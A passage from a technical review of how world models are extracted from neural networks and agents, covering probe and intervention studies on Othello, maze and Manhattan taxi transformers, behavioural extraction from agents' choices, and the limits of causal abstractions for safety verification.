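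Nonlinear probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for probes on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the change in later layers, which otherwise restored part of the original board.

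These interventions changed a single square at a time. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a larger intervention, which alters the activations after one possible move to match the board after another. It also suggests that Othello-GPT may rely only on surface statistics late in the game, when few continuations remain. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in all seven language models they trained on Othello.

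Transformers trained on mazes provide similar evidence. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to read a list of connections between neighbouring cells and write out the path from start to target. The two networks they studied solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. In the first layer, attention heads gathered information about the two cells in each connection at the semicolon that followed it. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections. When they switched on the feature for a connection that was not in the maze, the network often wrote a path through it. Switching features on changed the network's behaviour more effectively than switching them off.

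One of the networks failed on any maze whose description listed more connections than those in its training data. Yet when the researchers switched on an extra connection inside the network, it used that connection in 35 per cent of cases. Its internal representation could therefore handle some mazes that the network could not process as input. Like the Othello experiments, these interventions changed single features.

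### One network, two sets of rules

A network trained on varied data may need more than one world model. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games that share a board but differ in their rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. The networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly in both games of each pair.

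Chawla and colleagues found that the networks represented the boards of both games in much the same way. A linear probe trained on one game could be used to change a square in the other game nearly as well as a probe trained on that other game. Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered in 2023 that linear probes work well on Othello networks if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The networks' representation of the board had looked nonlinear only because people had labelled the discs by colour.

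The researchers also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. A single rotation of the activations converted one representation into the other. When they fed the network an ordinary game and applied the rotation in any layer but the last, its predictions for the scrambled game were nearly perfect. This is stronger evidence than changing one square because the intervention changes the whole state at once. It shows that the two notations share a representation, but doesn't test the rules that update it.

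Sharing a board is a problem when the same moves are legal in two games but lead to different positions. The best prediction then mixes the games. Suppose ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip are equally likely given the moves so far, and ordinary Othello has 10 legal next moves while NoMidFlip has 8. A move that is legal only in ordinary Othello should get a probability of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac1{10}$, or 5 per cent, and a move that is legal in both should get about 11 per cent.

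Chawla and colleagues found that the feed-forward part of layer 4 marks the squares where the two boards disagree, and an attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on. Without intervention, 48 per cent of the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing this circuit one way raised that share to 68 per cent, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1 per cent.

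With the circuit disabled, the network still placed 96 per cent of its probability on legal moves, down from 99.9 per cent. But the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.15 per cent. An extracted model that left out the switch between games would still score well on average but fail on the few inputs where the switch matters.

The network behaved differently with DelFlank. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 were still legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. On longer sequences that are legal in both games, probes read the DelFlank board from layer 5 with only 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for the ordinary board. The network had evidently come to represent the ordinary board early and mostly stopped representing the DelFlank one. A DelFlank model extracted from typical games would not show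 this. Chawla and colleagues changed probe directions and parts of a circuit, but did not use interchange interventions to test a complete model of either game's rules.

### An incoherent map of Manhattan

The taxi network is the most thorough case so far, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way streets. Each route gives a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E". One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

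All three networks passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly 100 per cent of their next turns followed a real street, and probes identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

Vafa and colleagues explain why checking only whether each single move is legal is too easy a test. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it has no information about the board. Two different positions may also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ.

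They therefore compared whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk network passed this compression test for only half of the states, and the other two networks passed it for 10 per cent or less.

They also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied, adding a street whenever a route needed one. The random-walk network's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across the city. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that occasional errors in following a correct map could not explain the network's result.

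The networks also had trouble with detours. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, the network trained on shortest paths completed only 8 per cent of its routes. The network trained on random walks handled those detours, but it completed about half of its routes when they replaced 75 per cent of its moves with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

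### A faithful map inside the same network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a mostly correct map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. In layer 18, they could use these averages to read the position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections, on rides not used to compute the averages.

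To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers tried to change its representation of the taxi's location. Suppose the destination is one move north of intersection A and one move west of intersection B. The prompt brings the taxi to A, so the right move is north. In layer 11, the researchers subtract the direction for A and add the direction for B. The test succeeds if the network now chooses west.

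Teleportation worked in at least one scene for 99.3 per cent of the 4,202 testable intersections. That criterion is lenient, because each intersection had about six scenes on average. Adding the direction of a random intersection succeeded in 8 per cent of scenes, and at that rate roughly 40 per cent of intersections would pass by chance. The results under stricter criteria are more convincing. Teleportation worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0 per cent of intersections, and in every scene for 65.8 per cent.

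A map must also include the streets between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues recovered the legal moves from the directions themselves. They applied the network's own output step to the average activations at each intersection, which gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections. They used two tests to find out where the streets lead.

In the steering test, they inserted an intersection's direction into an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets, and the correct intersection was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection from the activations during an ordinary ride. At intersections not used in training, the probes picked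 the correct next intersection out of 4,516 in 89.2 per cent of cases.

The lower figure is probably the better evidence that the network computes where a street leads, because the probe could compute part of the answer itself. The directions also encode latitude and longitude, so a probe for "north" might learn to pick out a location slightly further north, even if the network doesn't represent that particular street. Beckmann and colleagues prefer the probing test for comparing networks, because in a smaller network the steering score fell during later training while driving improved.

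### How overlapping directions cause illegal moves

If the network's map is good, its routes may look bad because it stores thousands of intersections in a small space. About 244 dimensions contain 90 per cent of the variation among 4,516 directions, and the angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees. Activity along one direction therefore also registers along others.

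For example, suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 360, and another intersection's direction is about 49 degrees from the true one. The reading along that other direction is $360 \times 0.65 = 234$, so unrelated activity would have to add more than 126 for the wrong intersection to have the higher reading. If the signal weakens to 244, an extra 86 is enough.

Often this is harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The taxi's next move is then still legal, and the network can recover its position from its record of recent moves. But if the signal weakens further, the network can mistake the taxi's intersection for a less similar one, and a move that is legal there may not exist where the taxi is.

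Weak signals are common on long rides when the destination is still far away. In training, a typical ride started 9 moves from its destination, but the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map typically started 32 moves away. States with at least 60 moves taken and 20 still to go are almost absent from the training data. In a rerun of the map test, they made up 5.4 per cent of all states and accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves.

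Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by cause:

- In 25 per cent, a wrong intersection with an overlapping direction was the most active.
- In 24 per cent, the right intersection was the most active, but others still promoted moves that were legal only there.
- In 29 per cent, the signal was so weak that the leading wrong intersection hardly overlapped with the right one.
- In 16 per cent, a separate signal to give up and stop was active, together with unusually high noise.

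Overlap therefore accounts for about half of the illegal moves, and weak signals and noise for most of the rest. Removing the noise from the position signal cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the group.

This also weakens the control that Vafa and colleagues used. They inserted errors at random, but the network's errors cluster on long rides and often follow streets that exist at some other intersection. A network that has a correct map but tracks its position poorly could produce that pattern.

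The compression test has a similar problem. In all 146 pairs of routes ending at the same intersection, the researchers could read the correct intersection from the network after either route, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Low scores mostly reflected how hard the rest of the ride was, not errors in the network's representation of the taxi's location.

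The explanation is incomplete. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but success on the detour test rose only from 63 to 72 per cent.

### Why the map does not predict the driving

Vafa and colleagues seem to have been wrong about the random-walk network's map but more accurate about the other two. The table gives percentages from Beckmann and colleagues.

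| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths, varied lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 13 | 17 | 99.6 |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 15 | 17 | 94 |
| Next intersections found by probing | 24 | 12 | 89 |
| Long rides without an illegal move | 72 | 75 | 92 |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 0 | 0.2 | 63 |

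The network that found shortest paths so well had one of the two worst maps. (The top row may understate it. A trained probe read its position correctly 92 per cent of the time, but moving the taxi along the probe's directions worked in only about a fifth of scenes.)

The random-walk result is encouraging for extraction because it shows that a network can contain a much better map than its behaviour suggests. Extraction can therefore still be worth trying when a network behaves poorly. An ordinary route planner could search the extracted map directly and would never lose track of the taxi, but any wrong streets in the map would still cause errors, which would build up along a route. Methods that extract a model from behaviour can give error bounds, but only for agents that are competent at the goals they are given.

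Verifying how the network drives takes much more than the map, because two experiments changed its driving while the streets stayed the same. The network also has a "goal compass", a pair of directions that encode which way the destination lies. When the researchers removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest rides that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. The researchers adjusted it and shortened the average route from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest path.

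Two networks with similar maps can make illegal moves at different rates. A smaller network, trained on random walks for six times as long, made an illegal move on about 3 per cent of long rides, compared with 8.5 per cent for the large one. A verifier that had only the map, and assumed that the network always tracks the taxi's position correctly, would predict no illegal moves from either.

Beckmann and colleagues also relied on the real map, which would not be available for an unmapped city. They computed each intersection's direction by averaging over visits to it, and they needed the map to tell which visits were to the same intersection. They confirmed that the network contained a known map, which is easier than extracting an unknown one.

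They also did not test a complete high-level model by interchange interventions. Teleportation resembles an interchange intervention, but it adds an average direction instead of copying the activations from another ride, and it checks only a single move next to the destination. A fuller test would copy the position from one ride into another, let the taxi continue, and compare every later move with what the map and compass predict. It would probably have to copy several recent positions too, because the network relies on them. Erasing them cut the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent.

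### Do recovered states have the right transitions?

Many environments, unlike a street map, involve chance. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states. At each step the process emits one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then moves to the next state with fixed probabilities. The transformers receive only the symbols. In the easy version, one of the states emits its most likely symbol 78 per cent of the time. In the hard version this falls to 24 per cent, so the symbols give little information about the state.

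All the networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. The study sorted their activations into four clusters, matched each cluster with a hidden state, and counted how often the activations moved from one cluster to another. The table compares these frequencies with the true transition probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly.

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Random states |
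|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

The result for the easy version would look like a success if it were not compared with the result from an untrained network. An ideal observer could name the current state in this version from the earlier symbols 56 per cent of the time, and even a network with random weights passes on enough of this information to give similar transitions. Only the medium version gives evidence that training helped. In the hard version, the recovered transitions are no better than random ones, although the network's predictions are close to the best that the symbols allow.

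That failure may reflect the choice of high-level model more than the network. An ideal predictor of this process stores a probability for each of the four states, not a single state. When the symbols are uninformative, these probabilities change smoothly and need not form four groups.

The study also replaced one activation with another from a different sequence and measured how much the predicted symbol probabilities changed. In the easy version, the change was about 27 times as large when the two activations belonged to different clusters as when they belonged to the same one. In the hard version it was about three times as large, and both changes were tiny. In a separate test, the study inserted the average activation of a chosen cluster. In the easy and medium versions, the right cluster's average brought the prediction closer to the true symbol probabilities for that state, while a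 wrong cluster's average did not. In the hard version, the wrong average worked about as well as the right one.

The swaps between sequences are the closest these studies come to interchange interventions on a high-level variable, because both activations come from real inputs. But they cover only one layer and one position, and they test only the prediction of the next symbol. The transition probabilities come from observing the network without intervening. Testing them by intervention would require setting the state at one step and checking whether the predictions several steps later match the known probabilities of where that state leads.

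## Is a faithful model of the network also a true model of the world?

An extracted model can be perfectly faithful to the network and still wrong about the world, because the definition of causal abstraction does not include the environment. Researchers who trained networks on board games and street maps could compare what they found with the real rules. When the rules are unknown, interchange interventions test only whether a high-level model matches the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats neural networks as the thing to explain, and the domain they work in as secondary. Pîslar and colleagues likewise define faithfulness as accuracy about a model's own reasoning process.

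### A false rule, faithfully extracted

In the example of the road with fog, fog lamps and collisions, suppose a small network is trained to predict collisions from the fog and the lamps, using data from 1,000 days. On 100 foggy days the lamps were on and cars collided, and on the other 900 days it was clear, the lamps were off and there were no collisions. Suppose the trained network copies its lamp input to its output and ignores the fog.

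A researcher proposes the high-level model "lamps cause collisions" and tests it. Copying the lamp signal from a foggy day into a clear one makes the network predict a collision, as the high-level model implies. The network's output matches the high-level model for every swap between recorded days, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 per cent.

Suppose a city wants to ban fog lamps. In the extracted model, a ban prevents every collision, so a verifier would approve it, but on the real road cars would still collide on the 100 foggy days.

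The test can also fail to reveal the mistake. Suppose the researcher had labelled the same activation "fog" and proposed that fog causes collisions. This model would also score 100 per cent, because in the records lamps are on exactly when there is fog. An expert would agree with the model and wrongly conclude that the network had learned the right rule. Test inputs with lamps on and no fog would distinguish the two models.

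In their work on the robot vacuum cleaner, Li and colleagues distinguish the world from the data that reach a network. Here the data are accurate, but they leave out the cases that would show which variable matters.

### What a wrong but faithful model is good for

If the researcher has the right label, an expert can see the arrow from lamps to collisions and reject it. That is an advantage over a black box that predicts well on every recorded day. The expert can replace the arrow with one from fog to collisions and use the corrected model to check plans such as the ban.

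But the corrected model no longer describes the network, which will still predict a collision on a clear day with lamps on. The uncorrected model is still needed to anticipate the network's mistakes. The IIA also doesn't support the new arrow, which is based on the expert's knowledge of roads.

When nobody knows the right rule, an expert may not spot the error. Extraction could still help by turning a general doubt about the network into a specific experiment. In this case, someone could switch on the lamps on a clear day and see whether cars collide.

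### When the two errors add

Could we measure how far the high-level model is from the network, measure how far the network is from the world, and add the two? We can if both errors are distances of the same kind. For an intervention $i$, let $E_i$ be what happens in the environment, $N_i$ what the network predicts and $H_i$ what the high-level model predicts. If the distance $d$ satisfies the triangle inequality, then

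$$d(H_i, E_i) \le d(H_i, N_i) + d(N_i, E_i)$$

Suppose a network predicts stopping distances to within 2 metres for every braking force and road surface. A high-level model that is always within 1 metre of the network is then within 3 metres of the truth. If the 2-metre figure comes only from tests on dry roads, the 3-metre bound doesn't cover icy ones. Average errors can be added to give a bound in the same way, as long as both averages cover the same cases with the same weights.

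The same calculation applies to ordinary accuracy. If the high-level model gives the network's answer on 95 per cent of inputs, and the network is right on 97 per cent of the same inputs, the model is right on at least 92 per cent. We can't use an IIA of 95 per cent in this calculation, because a swap puts the network in a state that combines two inputs. Usually no event in the world then determines the right answer, so there is no $E_i$ to compare with $H_i$ and $N_i$.

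For some networks, the second distance, between the network and the world, doesn't exist either. A collision-avoidance network outputs advice rather than future positions, so we can't measure in feet how far it departs from the laws of flight.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a case where two errors can be added. The first is the average difference between a transition probability recovered from an agent and the true probability. The second is the largest difference between that true probability and the probability when someone sets the action from outside. The errors can be added because both are differences between probabilities of the same next state after the same action. If the first is 0.05 and the second is 0.02, the recovered probabilities predict what the action would cause with an average error of at most 0.07.

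### Setting a variable and setting the thing it stands for

One can "turn on the lamps" by switching them on in the cars, changing the lamp entry in the network's input, or overwriting the lamp activation. The last two affect only the network, and both make it predict a collision. Only the first can show how lamps affect traffic. Similarly, moving the taxi inside the Manhattan network changed only the network's representation of the taxi's location, so it showed only how the network uses a location.

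Before treating an edit inside the network as a stand-in for a change in the world, researchers have to show that the network's response to the edit matches the environment's response to the change. This requires experiments on the environment or already trusted rules for how it behaves.

A network that predicts what follows an action may not predict what the action causes. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give conditions under which the two predictions coincide. The main condition is that whoever collected the data chose the actions at random, or at least that, given the state, no unmeasured factor influenced both the action and the outcome. For example, if drivers turn on their lights because of fog, and the state leaves out fog, the model will attribute the harm caused by fog to the lights.

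Richens and colleagues raise another objection to using edits to show that an agent has a world model. Such a test requires the agent to adapt its behaviour to the edit as if the world had changed. They argue that this practically assumes a causal world model from the start, and so risks circular reasoning. The objection is weaker against interchange interventions that test only a claim about the network's computation, because these tests can fail.

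### Reading transition probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues extract a world model from the agent's choices between either-or goals, without looking inside the network. For every goal, the agent's probability of success in its real environment must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible, has at least two actions and constant transition probabilities, and lets the agent reach every state from every other.

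Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 35 per cent of pushes, and we want to recover that number.

1. Choose a number of attempts, say ten, and a threshold $k$.
2. Give the robot an either-or goal. It can press button A and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most $k$ times. Or it can press button B and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than $k$ times.
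3. Record which button it presses first, then repeat with the next $k$, starting from 0.
4. Find the first $k$ at which it presses A, and divide by ten.

At $k = 2$, button A gives a 26 per cent chance of success and B gives 74 per cent. At $k = 3$, the chances are 51 and 49 per cent. A perfect robot therefore switches to A at 3, for an estimate of 0.3. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ might switch at 3 or at 4, because the two bets at $k = 3$ are nearly equal, but it can't switch anywhere else.

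Each attempt adds two sub-goals and pressing the button adds one, so ten attempts make a goal with 21 sub-goals. For the door and $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem's error bound is about 0.16 with ten attempts and about 0.05 with a hundred.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With the longest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's worst-case bound useless. But the average error still shrank as goals got longer, roughly as the bound would suggest.

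For the most experienced agents, raising the goal-length setting from 200 to 600 did not improve the estimates. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. They planned with a model estimated from limited experience, and better questions can't recover information the agents never had.

### The world's probabilities or the agent's?

Now suppose the robot plans as if the door opened on 60 per cent of pushes. It will switch buttons at $k = 6$, and the algorithm will return 0.6. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes a more competent robot. At $k = 5$ the robot bets on more than five openings and succeeds 9 per cent of the time, when the other bet would have succeeded 91 per cent.

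Richens and colleagues note that their result also holds if the agent is only near-optimal by the standards of its own world model. The algorithm then returns that model with the same error bound. From the same choices, the algorithm can therefore recover either the world's probabilities or the agent's mistaken ones, depending on whether the agent is near-optimal in the world or only by its own model.

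So a safety claim needs an independent estimate of $\delta$. But $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one in the real environment, and the researchers could calculate it only because they had built the environment. Success rates help somewhat, since a robot that achieves a goal 90 per cent of the time can't be more than 10 per cent worse than the best. However, the most informative goals are those near the switch, where even a perfect robot fails about half the time, so we can't tell from a 50 per cent success rate whether a robot is perfect or much worse.

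A world model inferred from an agent's value estimates depends explicitly on that agent. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from Q-values, an agent's estimates of the future reward that each action will bring, and searches for the transition probabilities that make these estimates consistent with each other and with the known rewards. Q-values for one goal may not be enough to identify these probabilities. In a maze with one exit, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so we cannot tell from an action's value which of them it leads to. Q-values for reaching a second exit elsewhere may distinguish the two squares.

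Letcher and colleagues recovered an almost perfect model of a simulated four-room maze using one goal when moves were deterministic, but needed 4 goals when wind disturbed the moves and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also recovered a model from an agent trained only to reach positions with a simulated arm. Policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at reaching chosen speeds. But a recovered model is only as accurate as the agent's Q-values, and it would be wrong if those values were consistent with each other but incorrect.

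### When the agent cannot see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may see only part of the environment, and it may randomize its choices, provided $\delta$ is below one half. At one half, it could flip a coin between the buttons every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Surprisingly, the second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. A robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, and nothing it does along the way changes the odds that the door opens. The only choice that matters is which button it presses first. To choose well, it must have the right odds, whether or not it can see the door.

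This depends heavily on the competence assumption, since it is hard to see how a robot that can't recognise the door would learn the odds. The goals are also about the true states, so the robot could achieve one without being able to tell that it had. If the goals were about observations instead, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long could also invalidate the proof.

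Nayebi uses goals about observations and gets a more limited result. Good performance lets us recover the probabilities of future observations after a given series of actions, but not, in general, the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden environments can look identical on every goal up to a given length.

Simple bets on whether an event will happen show only whether its probability is above or below one half. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the root-mean-square error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05. If the agent falls short of the best success rate by 1 per cent on average, the bound rises to 0.15. The result requires good performance only on average, which is easier to satisfy than a limit on the agent's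 shortfall for every goal. A verifier could use these probabilities if the harm in question shows up in the observations.

### How the routes compare

| | Interchange interventions | Choices between goals | Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Activations, with the ability to overwrite them | The agent's actions | The agent's value estimates |
| What the researcher supplies | A high-level model, an alignment or a search for one, and input pairs | A list of states and actions, and goals stated in those terms | States, actions, goals and their rewards |
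| Result | A tested account of intermediate steps | Transition probabilities | Transition probabilities |
| What the error measures | Mismatch with the network | Distance from the real environment, if the agent is competent enough | Mismatch with the agent's own estimates |

The behavioural approach needs no hypothesis about how the network works, and researchers can use it when a company keeps the weights secret. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that a related theorem by Richens and Everitt leaves open whether the recovered model is represented anywhere in the agent. The extraction method also assumes unlimited, exact queries. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can understate what an agent has learned, for example when it plans badly. The taxi network made illegal moves even though it had a good map.

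A table of transition probabilities can also leave out causes. If the state includes both fog and collisions, the probability of the next combined state usually doesn't determine whether fog affects collisions or collisions affect fog within the same step. A high-level model has arrows between its variables, but its tests support those arrows only as a description of the network's computation. Finding the direction of influence between actual fog and collisions requires studying real roads.

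### What the extracted model leaves out

Researchers have mostly tested abstractions on narrow tasks, such as adding months or checking whether a price lies between two bounds. Sun and Toneva's definition of a faithful interpretation also measures error on a fixed task. A safety specification, however, covers outcomes across a whole domain. If it forbids hitting pedestrians, the world model must include pedestrians, their movements and the effect of ice on braking. A faithful model of how a network judges the distance to a parked car may include none of these, and the omission won't lower its IIA.

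A network may have no reason to represent some features of the world. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work in several environments without being told which one they are in. They prove that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions, a sufficiently good agent's memory must distinguish them. Suppose a dry road and an icy one look alike at a bend. If the car must brake earlier on ice, a good driving network has to remember signs of ice. If the car is going slowly enough that the same braking works on both roads, the network can ignore the difference, and a model extracted from it might not include ice. A verifier that used this model to approve a higher speed limit would miss the danger.

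*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model of the environment from a model of what happens when a particular agent acts in it. In its example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1. One action resets the bit at random, the other leaves it unchanged, and each gives a noisy reading. If readings are right 80 per cent of the time, one reading makes an observer 80 per cent sure of the bit. If the bit is then left unchanged, a second matching reading raises this to 94 per cent and a third to 98 per cent. Because the evidence can keep accumulating, a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

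The controller never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it, so a model of the controller and environment together needs only five states. A model of the environment limited to the actions the controller takes also needs five, plus one that marks all other actions as unsupported. This small model is exact for the existing controller, but it can't predict what would happen after ten holds in a row. Someone who wants to check a new controller, or an emergency action that the old one never took, needs the larger model.

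The behavioural route can in principle cover every action in every state, but the number of questions grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states, which with five actions means recovering about 5.2 million transition probabilities. Twenty variables with the same five actions give about 5.5 trillion.

Rare events are hard to infer from an agent's choices, even in a small environment. Suppose an action causes a crash once in a thousand attempts, and the either-or goals involve 100 attempts. The chance of no crash is 90 per cent, so a perfect agent always bets on "at most $k$", even when $k$ is 0. It would make the same choices if the action never caused a crash, or caused one on 0.6 per cent of attempts. Distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand risk from no risk with these goals requires 693 attempts and an agent competent at goals with nearly 1,400 sub-goals.

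## Can a tested abstraction support a safety guarantee?

A high-level model can pass every test and still be wrong about untested cases. Suppose a researcher draws 3,000 interchange interventions independently at random, and the network gives the predicted output every time. If the true failure rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls below 5 per cent once $p$ is above roughly 0.1 per cent. The researcher can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. One failure among the 3,000 would raise this limit to about 0.16 per cent. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million interventions without a failure.

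The limit holds only for the distribution that the researcher sampled from. Suppose one test input in 10,000 shows an icy road, and the high-level model is wrong about every icy road. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 random tests include no ice. If the car then drives through a winter when half the roads are icy, the model will be wrong half the time.

If the change is small, the test still gives a weaker limit on failures in use. If no case is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the 0.1 per cent limit, or 1 per cent. Ice has become 5,000 times as likely, which gives a useless limit of 500 per cent. Testing every case avoids the problem. Geiger and colleagues did this for the 531,441 combinations in their shape-matching task, but few tasks are that small.

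### Errors over many steps

A world model usually has to predict many steps ahead. If each step is right with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, the first 10 steps are all right with probability 0.82, and the first 50 with probability 0.36. To get all 50 steps right 95 per cent of the time, each step must be right with probability of about 0.999, which takes roughly 3,000 tests without a failure to support.

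If we don't know how the errors depend on each other, the safe calculation is to add the 2 per cent failure rates for each step. This guarantees at least an 80 per cent chance that all steps are right over 10 steps, but guarantees nothing over 50. Multiplying the success rates is still valid without independence if each step has a 0.98 probability of being right when all the earlier steps were right. But single-step tests may not sample the states that long runs reach. In the Manhattan taxi network, for example, most illegal moves came late in long rides.

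### Equality and sound abstraction

Causal abstraction requires the high-level model and the network to agree exactly. Verification requires a sound abstraction, which must include every behavior the network can produce but may also include behaviors that never occur.

Suppose a car braking from a certain speed stops in 38 to 43 metres, depending on the road. A model that predicts 40 metres is close on average, but a verifier using it would approve braking for an obstacle 42 metres away, which the car might hit. A model that predicts 35 to 45 metres is also inexact, but it is sound because its range includes every possible stopping distance, so the car is safe if nothing stands within 45 metres. A prediction of 0 to 500 metres is also sound, but a verifier using it would approve almost nothing.

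To be sound, a tested causal model must predict a range instead of a single value, and the range must cover the largest possible error for every state and intervention the verifier will consider. Random tests can't establish that maximum, because they bound only how often errors occur. The verifier must also carry the full range through each step. If every step can add 3 metres of error, the range after ten steps extends 30 metres either side of the prediction, or further if the system amplifies earlier errors.

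### Merging states without hiding a danger

A high-level model usually merges detailed states that may behave differently. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of handling this. A Markov decision process gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The paper's main example is an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The process has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid.

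Grouping states that satisfy the same causes reduces the number of states. A cause here is a minimal set of conditions that suffices for an outcome. In the taxi example, one cause is having some charge left and being at the corner with the charging station, and whether the passenger is on board makes no difference to the grouping.

Suppose a group contains two states, $q$ and $r$, and a certain action causes a failure with probability 0.1 in $q$ and never in $r$. There are three ways to describe the group:

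- Take the average, so the action fails with probability 0.05.
- Give an interval, from 0 to 0.1.
- Treat it as a game, in which an opponent chooses whether the system is in $q$ or $r$ before the agent acts.

If the system keeps returning to $q$ and takes the action ten times, the real chance of failure is 65 per cent, while the averaged model predicts 40 per cent. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the interval and game versions always give lower and upper bounds on the true probability. The averaged version has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, the highest achievable probability of reaching a target is 0.6, but averaging gives 0.5 with one grouping and 1 with another.

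The bounds hold for any grouping, so a bad choice of causes makes them wide but not false. In tests on 14 standard problems, games with the finest causal grouping gave narrow bounds on 10. Averaging also often led to good decisions, but sometimes to very bad ones.

The method is hard to apply to a neural network because it begins with an exact analysis of the full detailed model. Some searches for causes timed out after 12 hours. Causes found on small versions of a problem shrank larger versions to less than a fifth of their size, but the resulting policy was sometimes the worst possible. The bounds apply to the detailed model, which may itself not match the real world.

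### Abstractions for more than one environment

An abstraction fitted to data from one environment may fail in another. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, look for one that works for every distribution of outside influences within a chosen distance of the observed one. Their algorithm alternates between shifting the data, within that distance, to make the abstraction's error as large as possible and adjusting the abstraction to reduce that error.

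The abstraction is a matrix $T$ that turns low-level values into high-level ones. Let $e$ be its error on the unshifted data for one intervention, $r_\ell$ and $r_h$ the sizes of the shifts allowed in the two models, and $\lVert T \rVert$ the most that $T$ can stretch a change. The worst squared error, averaged over interventions, is at most the average of

$$\left(r_h + e + r_\ell \lVert T \rVert\right)^2$$

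Suppose $e$ is 3 for every intervention, both shifts are 1, and $T$ can double a change. The bound is then $(1+3+2)^2 = 36$, compared with a squared error of 9 on the unshifted data.

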